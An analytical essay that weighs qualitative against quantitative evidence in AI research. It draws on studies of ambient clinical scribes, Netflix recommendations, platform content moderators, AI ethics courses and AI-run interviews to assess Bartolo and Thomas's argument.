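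The most useful study for deciding what to measure is *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, by Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026). They interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area and shadowed five of them. Ten doctors described listening more actively or engaging more with patients. But the doctors had also begun to talk for the benefit of the software. When patients said that it hurt "here", doctors had to ask them to name the place, or name it themselves, because the microphone could not pick up pointing. One felt awkward listing aloud all the symptoms that a patient did not have. A doctor who does this while facing the patient scores perfectly on eye contact, although part of the doctor's attention is on the note. Eye contact is therefore a poorer proxy for attention when a scribe is in use, and the researchers needed the doctors' accounts to show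 this. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, found the same habit in England, where they interviewed 45 people and observed 16 hours of consultations.

The Toronto doctors raised other problems that the timing studies did not cover. One spent two to five minutes of a 10-to-15-minute appointment explaining the scribe to each new patient, which makes a saving of 23 seconds look small. Five said they now remembered patients less well, and one suspected that typing had helped them remember the details.

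Seven of the 17 doctors also described patients who held something back or wanted the scribe turned off. Huang and colleagues did not interview patients, so these accounts are partly the doctors' guesses about what patients were thinking. When van Linschoten and colleagues asked Dutch patients directly, most said the scribe did not inhibit them. But the interviewers recorded and transcribed these conversations with Microsoft Teams, and a patient who dislikes being recorded by software would probably have declined to take part.

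### Where companies and users disagree

The essay's real examples come mostly from digital platforms, where the company holds the data and outsiders have little besides their own experience. Influencers on Instagram believe that its algorithms secretly show their posts to fewer people, which they call "shadowbanning". Instagram told them this was not happening. Bartolo and Thomas report that Kelley Cotter interviewed influencers about the dispute and described the company's conduct as "black box gaslighting", meaning that a platform can make users doubt what they know and discredit sound criticism because people assume it understands its own algorithms.

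Bartolo and Thomas do not say how many influencers Cotter interviewed, but the number matters less here than what the interviews are used to show. The interviews are good evidence that influencers distrust Instagram's explanations and cannot check them, but poor evidence that Instagram downranked anyone, since a post may reach fewer people simply because fewer people liked it. Finding out whether Instagram did so would require its ranking data or an experiment with matched accounts. Bartolo and Thomas are careful to claim only that influencers cannot convincingly dispute the company's account, without saying that the influencers are right.

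Bartolo and Thomas's other example is about Netflix. In a widely cited paper, Netflix employees say its recommendations influence "choice for about 80% of hours streamed". Mattias Frey studied adults in Britain and the United States through a representative survey and a small number of interviews. Fewer than one in five said they relied primarily on Netflix's recommendations when deciding which films to watch. Bartolo and Thomas find a "stark contrast" between the two figures.

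The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Netflix's figure is the share of hours streamed that recommendations influenced at all, while Frey's is the share of people who rely mainly on them. Suppose 100 subscribers each watch ten hours a month. Eighteen of them choose mainly from recommendations, which makes 180 hours. The other 82 rely mainly on friends or reviews, but for three-quarters of their viewing, or 615 hours, they also noticed the title in a row of suggestions. Recommendations then have some influence on 795 of the 1,000 hours, close to Netflix's 80%, although only 18% of the subscribers rely mainly on them. Frey also asked about films, whereas Netflix's hours include series, and one accepted suggestion can lead to 40 hours of episodes.

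So the two figures could both be correct. But neither shows what people would have watched without recommendations, so neither measures "influence" in the ordinary sense. An experiment that switched recommendations off for some subscribers would measure it better than more interviews would. The number Bartolo and Thomas set against the company's came from a survey, as did the patients' figures in the English emergency departments.

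Interviews matter more in the essay's examples about work. Sarah T. Roberts interviewed the people who remove violent and traumatic material from platforms such as Facebook. Their decisions also supply training data for automated filters. According to Bartolo and Thomas, Roberts's pioneering research drew attention to these workers' conditions, which often include poor pay and a lack of psychological support. A company can publish how many posts it removed and how quickly without revealing these conditions.

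Mark Graham and colleagues studied people who do small online jobs, most of whom live in the Global South and work for clients in the Global North. In semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher prepares topics but lets the conversation move beyond them, workers said they felt unable to bargain for better pay. Bartolo and Thomas stress this finding because the World Bank and several governments have promoted online work as a way out of poverty. A count of jobs created would look like success even if workers couldn't bargain. The essay gives no sample size for either study, so it shows that these conditions exist but not what share of workers face them.

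### What people know about themselves

One objection is that people often misjudge what affects them. Shah, Crowell and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, interviewed 22 Stanford physicians who had tried DAX. One estimated that it saved five minutes in a half-hour visit, another thought that notes now took longer, and 28 of 45 comments about time were positive. In the UCLA trial, the same product saved 1.7% of note-writing time, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The physicians' accounts and the trial result may both be accurate, since nine of the 22 Stanford physicians used the scribe in more than 70% of their visits. But it would be unwise to estimate the time saved from the physicians' comments. The same is true of *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, which didn't time its participants but found that 81% agreed at least slightly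 that a scribe had saved them time.

People are more reliable when they describe how something felt. One Stanford physician said, "I don't know if it saved time, but it saved anxiety." All 16 comments about mental effort were positive. A much larger study, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. Its senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, thinks the time savings are too small to fully explain changes in burnout. The comments about mental effort suggest that having to remember and type while listening may tire doctors more than the minutes it takes. Researchers would still have to test that idea, but they would be unlikely to get it from measuring time.

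Bartolo and Thomas anticipate the objection that Netflix viewers may underestimate how much they rely on recommendations. They argue that this mistake would itself be a "critically important finding". Many people want regulators to make platforms give users more control over what an algorithm shows them. Viewers who think the algorithm barely affects them may never open the settings, in which case the controls will do little to limit the platform's power.

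This is a good reply, but someone must also measure what viewers actually do, or nobody can say that they are mistaken. Whether such viewers ignore the settings is also a question about behaviour, which a platform could answer by counting how many people change them. The reply doesn't help when the question is about the effect itself. A doctor's false belief that a scribe saves five minutes may explain why the doctor likes it, but a hospital that books extra patients because of that belief will run late.

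Small samples are the other difficulty. Five of the 17 Toronto doctors (29%) mentioned poorer recall. Even if the 17 had been a random sample, the true share among doctors like them could plausibly lie between 10% and 56%. But they were volunteers, and a doctor who did not mention recall may not have thought of it. Huang and colleagues accordingly say that such counts did not determine how much weight they gave each theme.

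A small sample can still be enough to discover that a problem exists. If a fraction $p$ of people have had some experience, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen interviewees has had it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one person in ten has had an experience, the chance that at least one interviewee has had it is 83% with 17 interviews and over 99% with 48. If only 2% of people have had it, the chance is 29% with 17 interviews and 62% with 48. This is awkward for the essay, which recommends qualitative research partly because large studies "overlook outliers". A small study will usually not include the outliers unless researchers look for them. Shah, Crowell and colleagues did so by inviting physicians who hardly used the scribe and the two who had dropped out.

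A large sample can also be unrepresentative. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,202 Stanford patients, of whom 70.1% found the scribe helpful and 18.9% did not want it at their next visit. The survey went only to English speakers, about 60% of those who answered were 70 or older, and the researchers did not know the response rate. They did not ask the 416 patients who didn't want the scribe for their reasons, and they suggest interviews as the next step.

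Bartolo and Thomas open their essay with an epigraph from the Harvard social scientist Gary King: "All research is qualitative; some is also quantitative." King's published work on method supports neither side as much as the epigraph suggests. In *Good Research and Bad Research*, Walsh and King (1993) replied to a critic of quantitative studies of infant day care. They thought his criticisms were fundamentally correct but equally true of much qualitative research. Impressive tables and vivid anecdotes can both mislead people. They argue that good research of either kind lets researchers discover that they are wrong and indicates how uncertain the conclusions are. In *How Not to Lie Without Statistics*, King and Powell (2008) add that many misunderstandings common in writing about qualitative research also occur in quantitative work under other names.

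By this standard, the essay is right about people's experiences but too quick to accept claims about what caused them. Bartolo and Thomas object to telling people that their experiences aren't "real or valid" because an effect fails a test of statistical significance. A patient who felt ignored still felt that way, whatever the test shows. But whether the scribe was to blame is a separate question, since the doctor may just have been tired. Walsh and King want researchers to test a theory on different data from those that suggested it, and the new data can be qualitative or quantitative. Researchers could test the Toronto doctors' worry about memory by assigning scribes at random and, a month later, asking the doctors what they remember about each patient.

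## The divide between computer scientists and social scientists, and how the essay was received

Bartolo and Thomas blame the neglect of qualitative work partly on a divide between computer scientists and social scientists, who hold over-simplified ideas of each other. Joint projects often leave the divide in place, with social scientists observing and handling the ethics while data scientists build. Bartolo and Thomas quote a description of this arrangement: "social scientists do the incalculable, data scientists do the calculable."

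One problem with this arrangement is that social scientists join only after someone has chosen the system's data, categories and metric. Six months before the essay, *Qualitative Analysis for Human Centered AI* (Papakyriakopoulos, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) proposed using qualitative analysis while building a model, to help scientists select its data, variables and design. With the stroke model, for instance, someone who had studied how patients come to be diagnosed could have warned the team about billing codes before training began.

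### The "ethical unicorn"

Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021), in *You Can't Sit With Us*, criticise the ideal of the "ethical unicorn", a technologist expected to solve the social problems of AI as well as the technical ones after a little ethics training. They trace this ideal to the way universities teach. They surveyed 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities and read the 84 syllabi that were public and in English. Only one course taught methods from the humanities or social sciences as a supplement to computational thinking, and none listed a discussion of the limits of its own discipline. Only five were open to students from different fields or involved teaching across fields.

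The essay draws on this study for its account of the divide, but gives less attention to how far each side excluded the other. Some courses in the humanities and social sciences taught that quantitative fixes are inadequate because they leave too much out. Teachers in those departments rarely assigned anything by a computer scientist, and some assumed knowledge of ethical theory that engineering students wouldn't have. Computer science departments ran only about a third of the courses, while humanities, social science and professional departments together ran about half. At the University of California, Berkeley, the law school, the information school, the computer science department and the history department each ran their own courses.

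A syllabus is only a plan, so a teacher may have discussed other disciplines that it doesn't mention. Raji and colleagues also don't test whether students who learn together later build better systems. They note that salespeople and executives often make the harmful decisions, sometimes without telling the engineers what the product is for. That limits what any course for engineers can achieve.

Later evidence on teaching is limited. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) used a language model to look for themes in syllabi from several types of American university. According to the model's analysis, most discussion of fairness in one group still concerned standard definitions, measures and ways of reducing bias.

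### Who does the work and how companies judge it

Bartolo and Thomas also say that more and more advertisements for AI ethicists require a computer science degree, but they give no count. Their other source on the industry, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), allows a partial check. In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations whose work included making AI systems fairer or more accountable. Ten had studied social science, eight computer science, seven law and policy, and one economics.

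The field does not seem closed to social scientists, although the researchers found people through personal recommendations, and the advertisements may have changed since. Advertisements also played little part in bringing most of these people to the work. Companies had recruited only eight of them from outside into official responsible AI roles. Another seven had moved into such roles internally, and the other 11 volunteered on top of their official jobs.

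The interviews support the essay's claim about revenue more strongly. Interviewees most commonly said that their employers measured them on work that generates revenue. Those in product teams often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or customers lost. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* describes similar incentives, quoting one practitioner who said, "We're rewarded for shipping the model."

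Rakova and colleagues also report that companies did not prioritise qualitative work, as Bartolo and Thomas say. The reason was that engineering teams often lacked the skills for it. A company can fix that by hiring, which is easier than changing what one discipline thinks of another.

The interviewees also saw a use for metrics. Most said that one of their biggest difficulties was the lack of a metric that captured what their work achieved, which made it hard to get credit for it. Some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. In an ideal company, they said, product teams would have responsible AI among their performance targets, and staff reviews would take account of qualitative work. Thomas might worry about the performance targets, since a team with a fairness target may learn to meet the number and do nothing more.

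Avoiding bad publicity was among companies' strongest motives to act. Some interviewees asked hypothetical questions in meetings, such as "What if ProPublica found out about …?" ProPublica had become known in this field for comparing error rates, so these interviewees benefited from the threat of a quantitative investigation.

### Remedies for individual readers

Bartolo and Thomas end by recommending that people read outside their own area, and they offer several reading lists. They suggest following a researcher from a neighbouring field on Twitter, inviting them onto a panel and letting a collaboration develop. They also ask whether readers' universities or companies could do more to reward interdisciplinary work, and quote Willard McCarty, a professor of humanities computing, who says that professional rewards for it are rare.

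Most of this advice addresses misunderstanding between the disciplines. It takes little effort, and a reader can start the same day. The essay itself came from a collaboration between a mathematician and a social scientist. But the advice does little about the other causes that Bartolo and Thomas name. A data scientist who follows a sociologist on Twitter still has the same revenue target, and the company may still ask for a computer science degree in its next job advertisement. Rakova and colleagues found that volunteers sometimes put their careers at risk by doing unpaid work on fairness. Asking individuals to read more and make more contacts in their own time adds to that unpaid work.

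Other proposals address the causes more directly. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups wanted people at many levels of a company to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. Raji and colleagues suggest joint courses in which students from different departments complete projects together and people harmed by algorithms come to speak. Neither team tested its proposals. A veto would at least give a social scientist's finding some force once the product team wants to launch.

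### A quiet reception

The essay seems to have drawn little published discussion. Thomas (2025) left it out of *A Decade of Writing Stuff That People, To My Surprise, Actually Read*, a selection of some of her most popular and influential posts, though she included the 2019 post on metrics.

She also included a 2025 post with a related argument about expertise. A microbiologist had found hundreds of errors in a paper that used AI to classify enzymes. For Thomas, this showed how hard it is to judge claims about AI outside one's own field, and how incentives reward flashy results over careful checking. The missing expertise was in biology, so her complaint about computer scientists working alone applies well beyond the humanities.

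### Humanities or social science?

Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) have since made a similar case at greater length in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*. They do not cite the essay, but they define humanities research, which the essay does not. They describe it as the study of people, groups and the cultural objects that people create, to understand how those objects create or reflect meaning. Its methods include close reading, historical synthesis and placing a work in its context. To analyse Claude McKay's 1912 poetry collection *Constab Ballads*, for example, a scholar has to learn McKay's version of a Jamaican dialect, know Caribbean history and understand how the book came to be printed as it was.

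By this definition, most of the essay's evidence comes from outside the humanities. The interviews with content moderators and online workers were about pay and working conditions, not the interpretation of a cultural object. The research on racial categories fits better because it uses history to explain the boxes on a form. Bartolo and Thomas describe the divide as one between computer scientists and *social* scientists, and they use the phrase "humanities research" only once outside the title.

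The border between the humanities and the social sciences is blurred. Klein and colleagues count interviews among the things humanities scholars do, and Times Higher Education's *Humanities cuts leave us defenceless in the age of AI* calls qualitative methods a speciality of the humanities. In the journal *Daedalus*, Nelson (2026) credits social science with the ability to "historicize the apparently unprecedented", which many historians would consider their own work. Still, the label matters in practice. A company persuaded by the essay's evidence would have a good reason to hire a sociologist but would have learned little about why it might need a literary scholar.

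Philosophy presents the opposite difficulty, since it belongs to the humanities but seldom involves qualitative research. It is the one humanities discipline with a firm place in the study of AI ethics. Klein and colleagues cite a count in which philosophy made up 11% of the papers at the main academic conference on fairness in computing, and no other humanities discipline had enough papers for its own category. They suspect that analytic philosophy appeals to engineers because it generalises about people or isolates one variable at a time, as engineers do. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's recommended procedure for choosing a fairness metric might be an example.

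Klein and colleagues show better than the essay does what the rest of the humanities could contribute. They object to treating training data as a uniform raw material, like oil, and want developers to record who wrote each text, when, and how it entered the collection. Historians of slavery have thought hard about people whom the records leave out. Jessica Marie Johnson, one of the paper's authors, borrows the "null value" from databases to keep a place for people whose stories nobody can recover. This is an alternative to filling gaps with synthetic data, which can make an incomplete dataset look complete. Klein and colleagues also describe a project in which humanities scholars are building a language model trained only on nineteenth-century English writing, so that researchers can run counterfactual experiments on the past.

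Some of Klein and colleagues' other claims are weaker. They advise AI researchers to "abandon the chase" for a representative dataset, because every dataset reflects a perspective. That is true, but Buolamwini and Gebru exposed the failures of face analysis by assembling a set of photographs much less lopsided than existing ones. Klein and colleagues also say that the cost of "minimal gains" in performance is growing exponentially. "Minimal" poorly describes a period in which leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled, even if many of the tasks were faulty.

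Their most useful points are about the terms of collaboration. They warn of "extraction", in which computer scientists take ideas from the humanities, and the credit for them, while the departments that produced the ideas lose the means to continue. Humanities researchers, they say, teach more, earn less and have far smaller grants. They therefore want humanities researchers to join projects at the start, as co-authors, with grants that pay for their time, students and staff. An invitation to sit on a panel would not meet these terms. They would benefit from such an arrangement themselves, but their argument addresses money and credit, which the essay largely leaves to a closing question.

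Hemment and Kommers, in *Why the Humanities must shape the future of AI*, go further in rejecting the old division of labour. They want artists, sociologists, historians and poets to help design the technology as well as study its effects. They argue that AI is undergoing a "qualitative turn", because for most of its history its inputs and outputs were mainly numbers, and people now use it through language. This strengthens the case for having skilled readers judge what a model writes. The earlier problem remains, though, because developers still train the model by reducing a number, and someone has to turn the readers' judgment into that number.

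### Interviews without an interviewer

Bartolo and Thomas did not consider the possibility that AI could conduct large numbers of qualitative interviews. According to Social Science Space's *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in March 2026 that an AI interviewer had questioned nearly 81,000 people about their visions for AI, in 70 languages and 159 countries. Anthropic called this the largest qualitative study ever done and said that such tools make rich, open-ended interviews possible on a very large scale.

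If that is right, one of the main weaknesses of interviews becomes less serious. Small studies usually miss rare experiences, but among 81,000 randomly chosen people, an experience that one person in 10,000 has had would turn up about eight times. Cost also becomes less of an objection. However, people who agree to talk to an AI are not a random sample, and those who most dislike the technology are probably the most likely to refuse.

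Reading all 81,000 interviews at ten minutes each would take one person 13,500 hours, or about seven years of full-time work, so any research team would have to read a selection or leave most of the reading to software. Social Science Space notes that "qualitative" refers to both a study's purpose and its type of data. If software sorts the interviews into themes and reports the percentages, the result is close to a survey with open questions. That can be very informative, but it isn't the kind of study in which a researcher notices one odd remark and changes the question.

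Many qualitative researchers had already rejected AI for their own analysis before Anthropic's announcement. In an open letter, 419 researchers from 38 countries called generative AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis". In reflexive analysis, researchers treat their own background and reactions as part of how they interpret the material. Goh (2026) replies in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* that the claim that AI can't make meaning contradicts what researchers find when they use the tools carefully.

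The two sides may be arguing about different things. If the signatories mean that AI produces poor interpretations, their claim is empirical, and a better model could disprove it. If they mean that reflexive analysis requires a person to examine their own part in it, then even an excellent interpretation by a machine would not be reflexive analysis. The second position is easier to defend, but it rules out far fewer uses of AI. A hospital could accept it and still use AI to find every patient comment that mentions being ignored.

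*Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted* (2025) takes a position between the two. Qualitative researchers already use AI, mostly general-purpose tools, but describe this as a limitation of their work. The paper attributes the tools' current faults to their design and calls for tools that are transparent, reproducible, private and suited to interpretation.

Crockett (2026), also in *Daedalus*, warns that wholesale automation could reverse recent progress in diversifying both the people whom social scientists study and the questions they ask. Anthropic questioned people in 159 countries, which partly addresses the concern about who is studied, but not the concern about questions, since a company that sells AI was asking people about their hopes for AI.

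In the essay's best examples, by contrast, outsiders asked about things that companies had little reason to publicise, such as the pay and psychological support of content moderators. A moderator might not tell interviewing software run by the platform that the job is unbearable. But the same software could let a trade union or a small university team interview thousands of moderators in their own languages, if the moderators could trust it to keep their answers from their employer.
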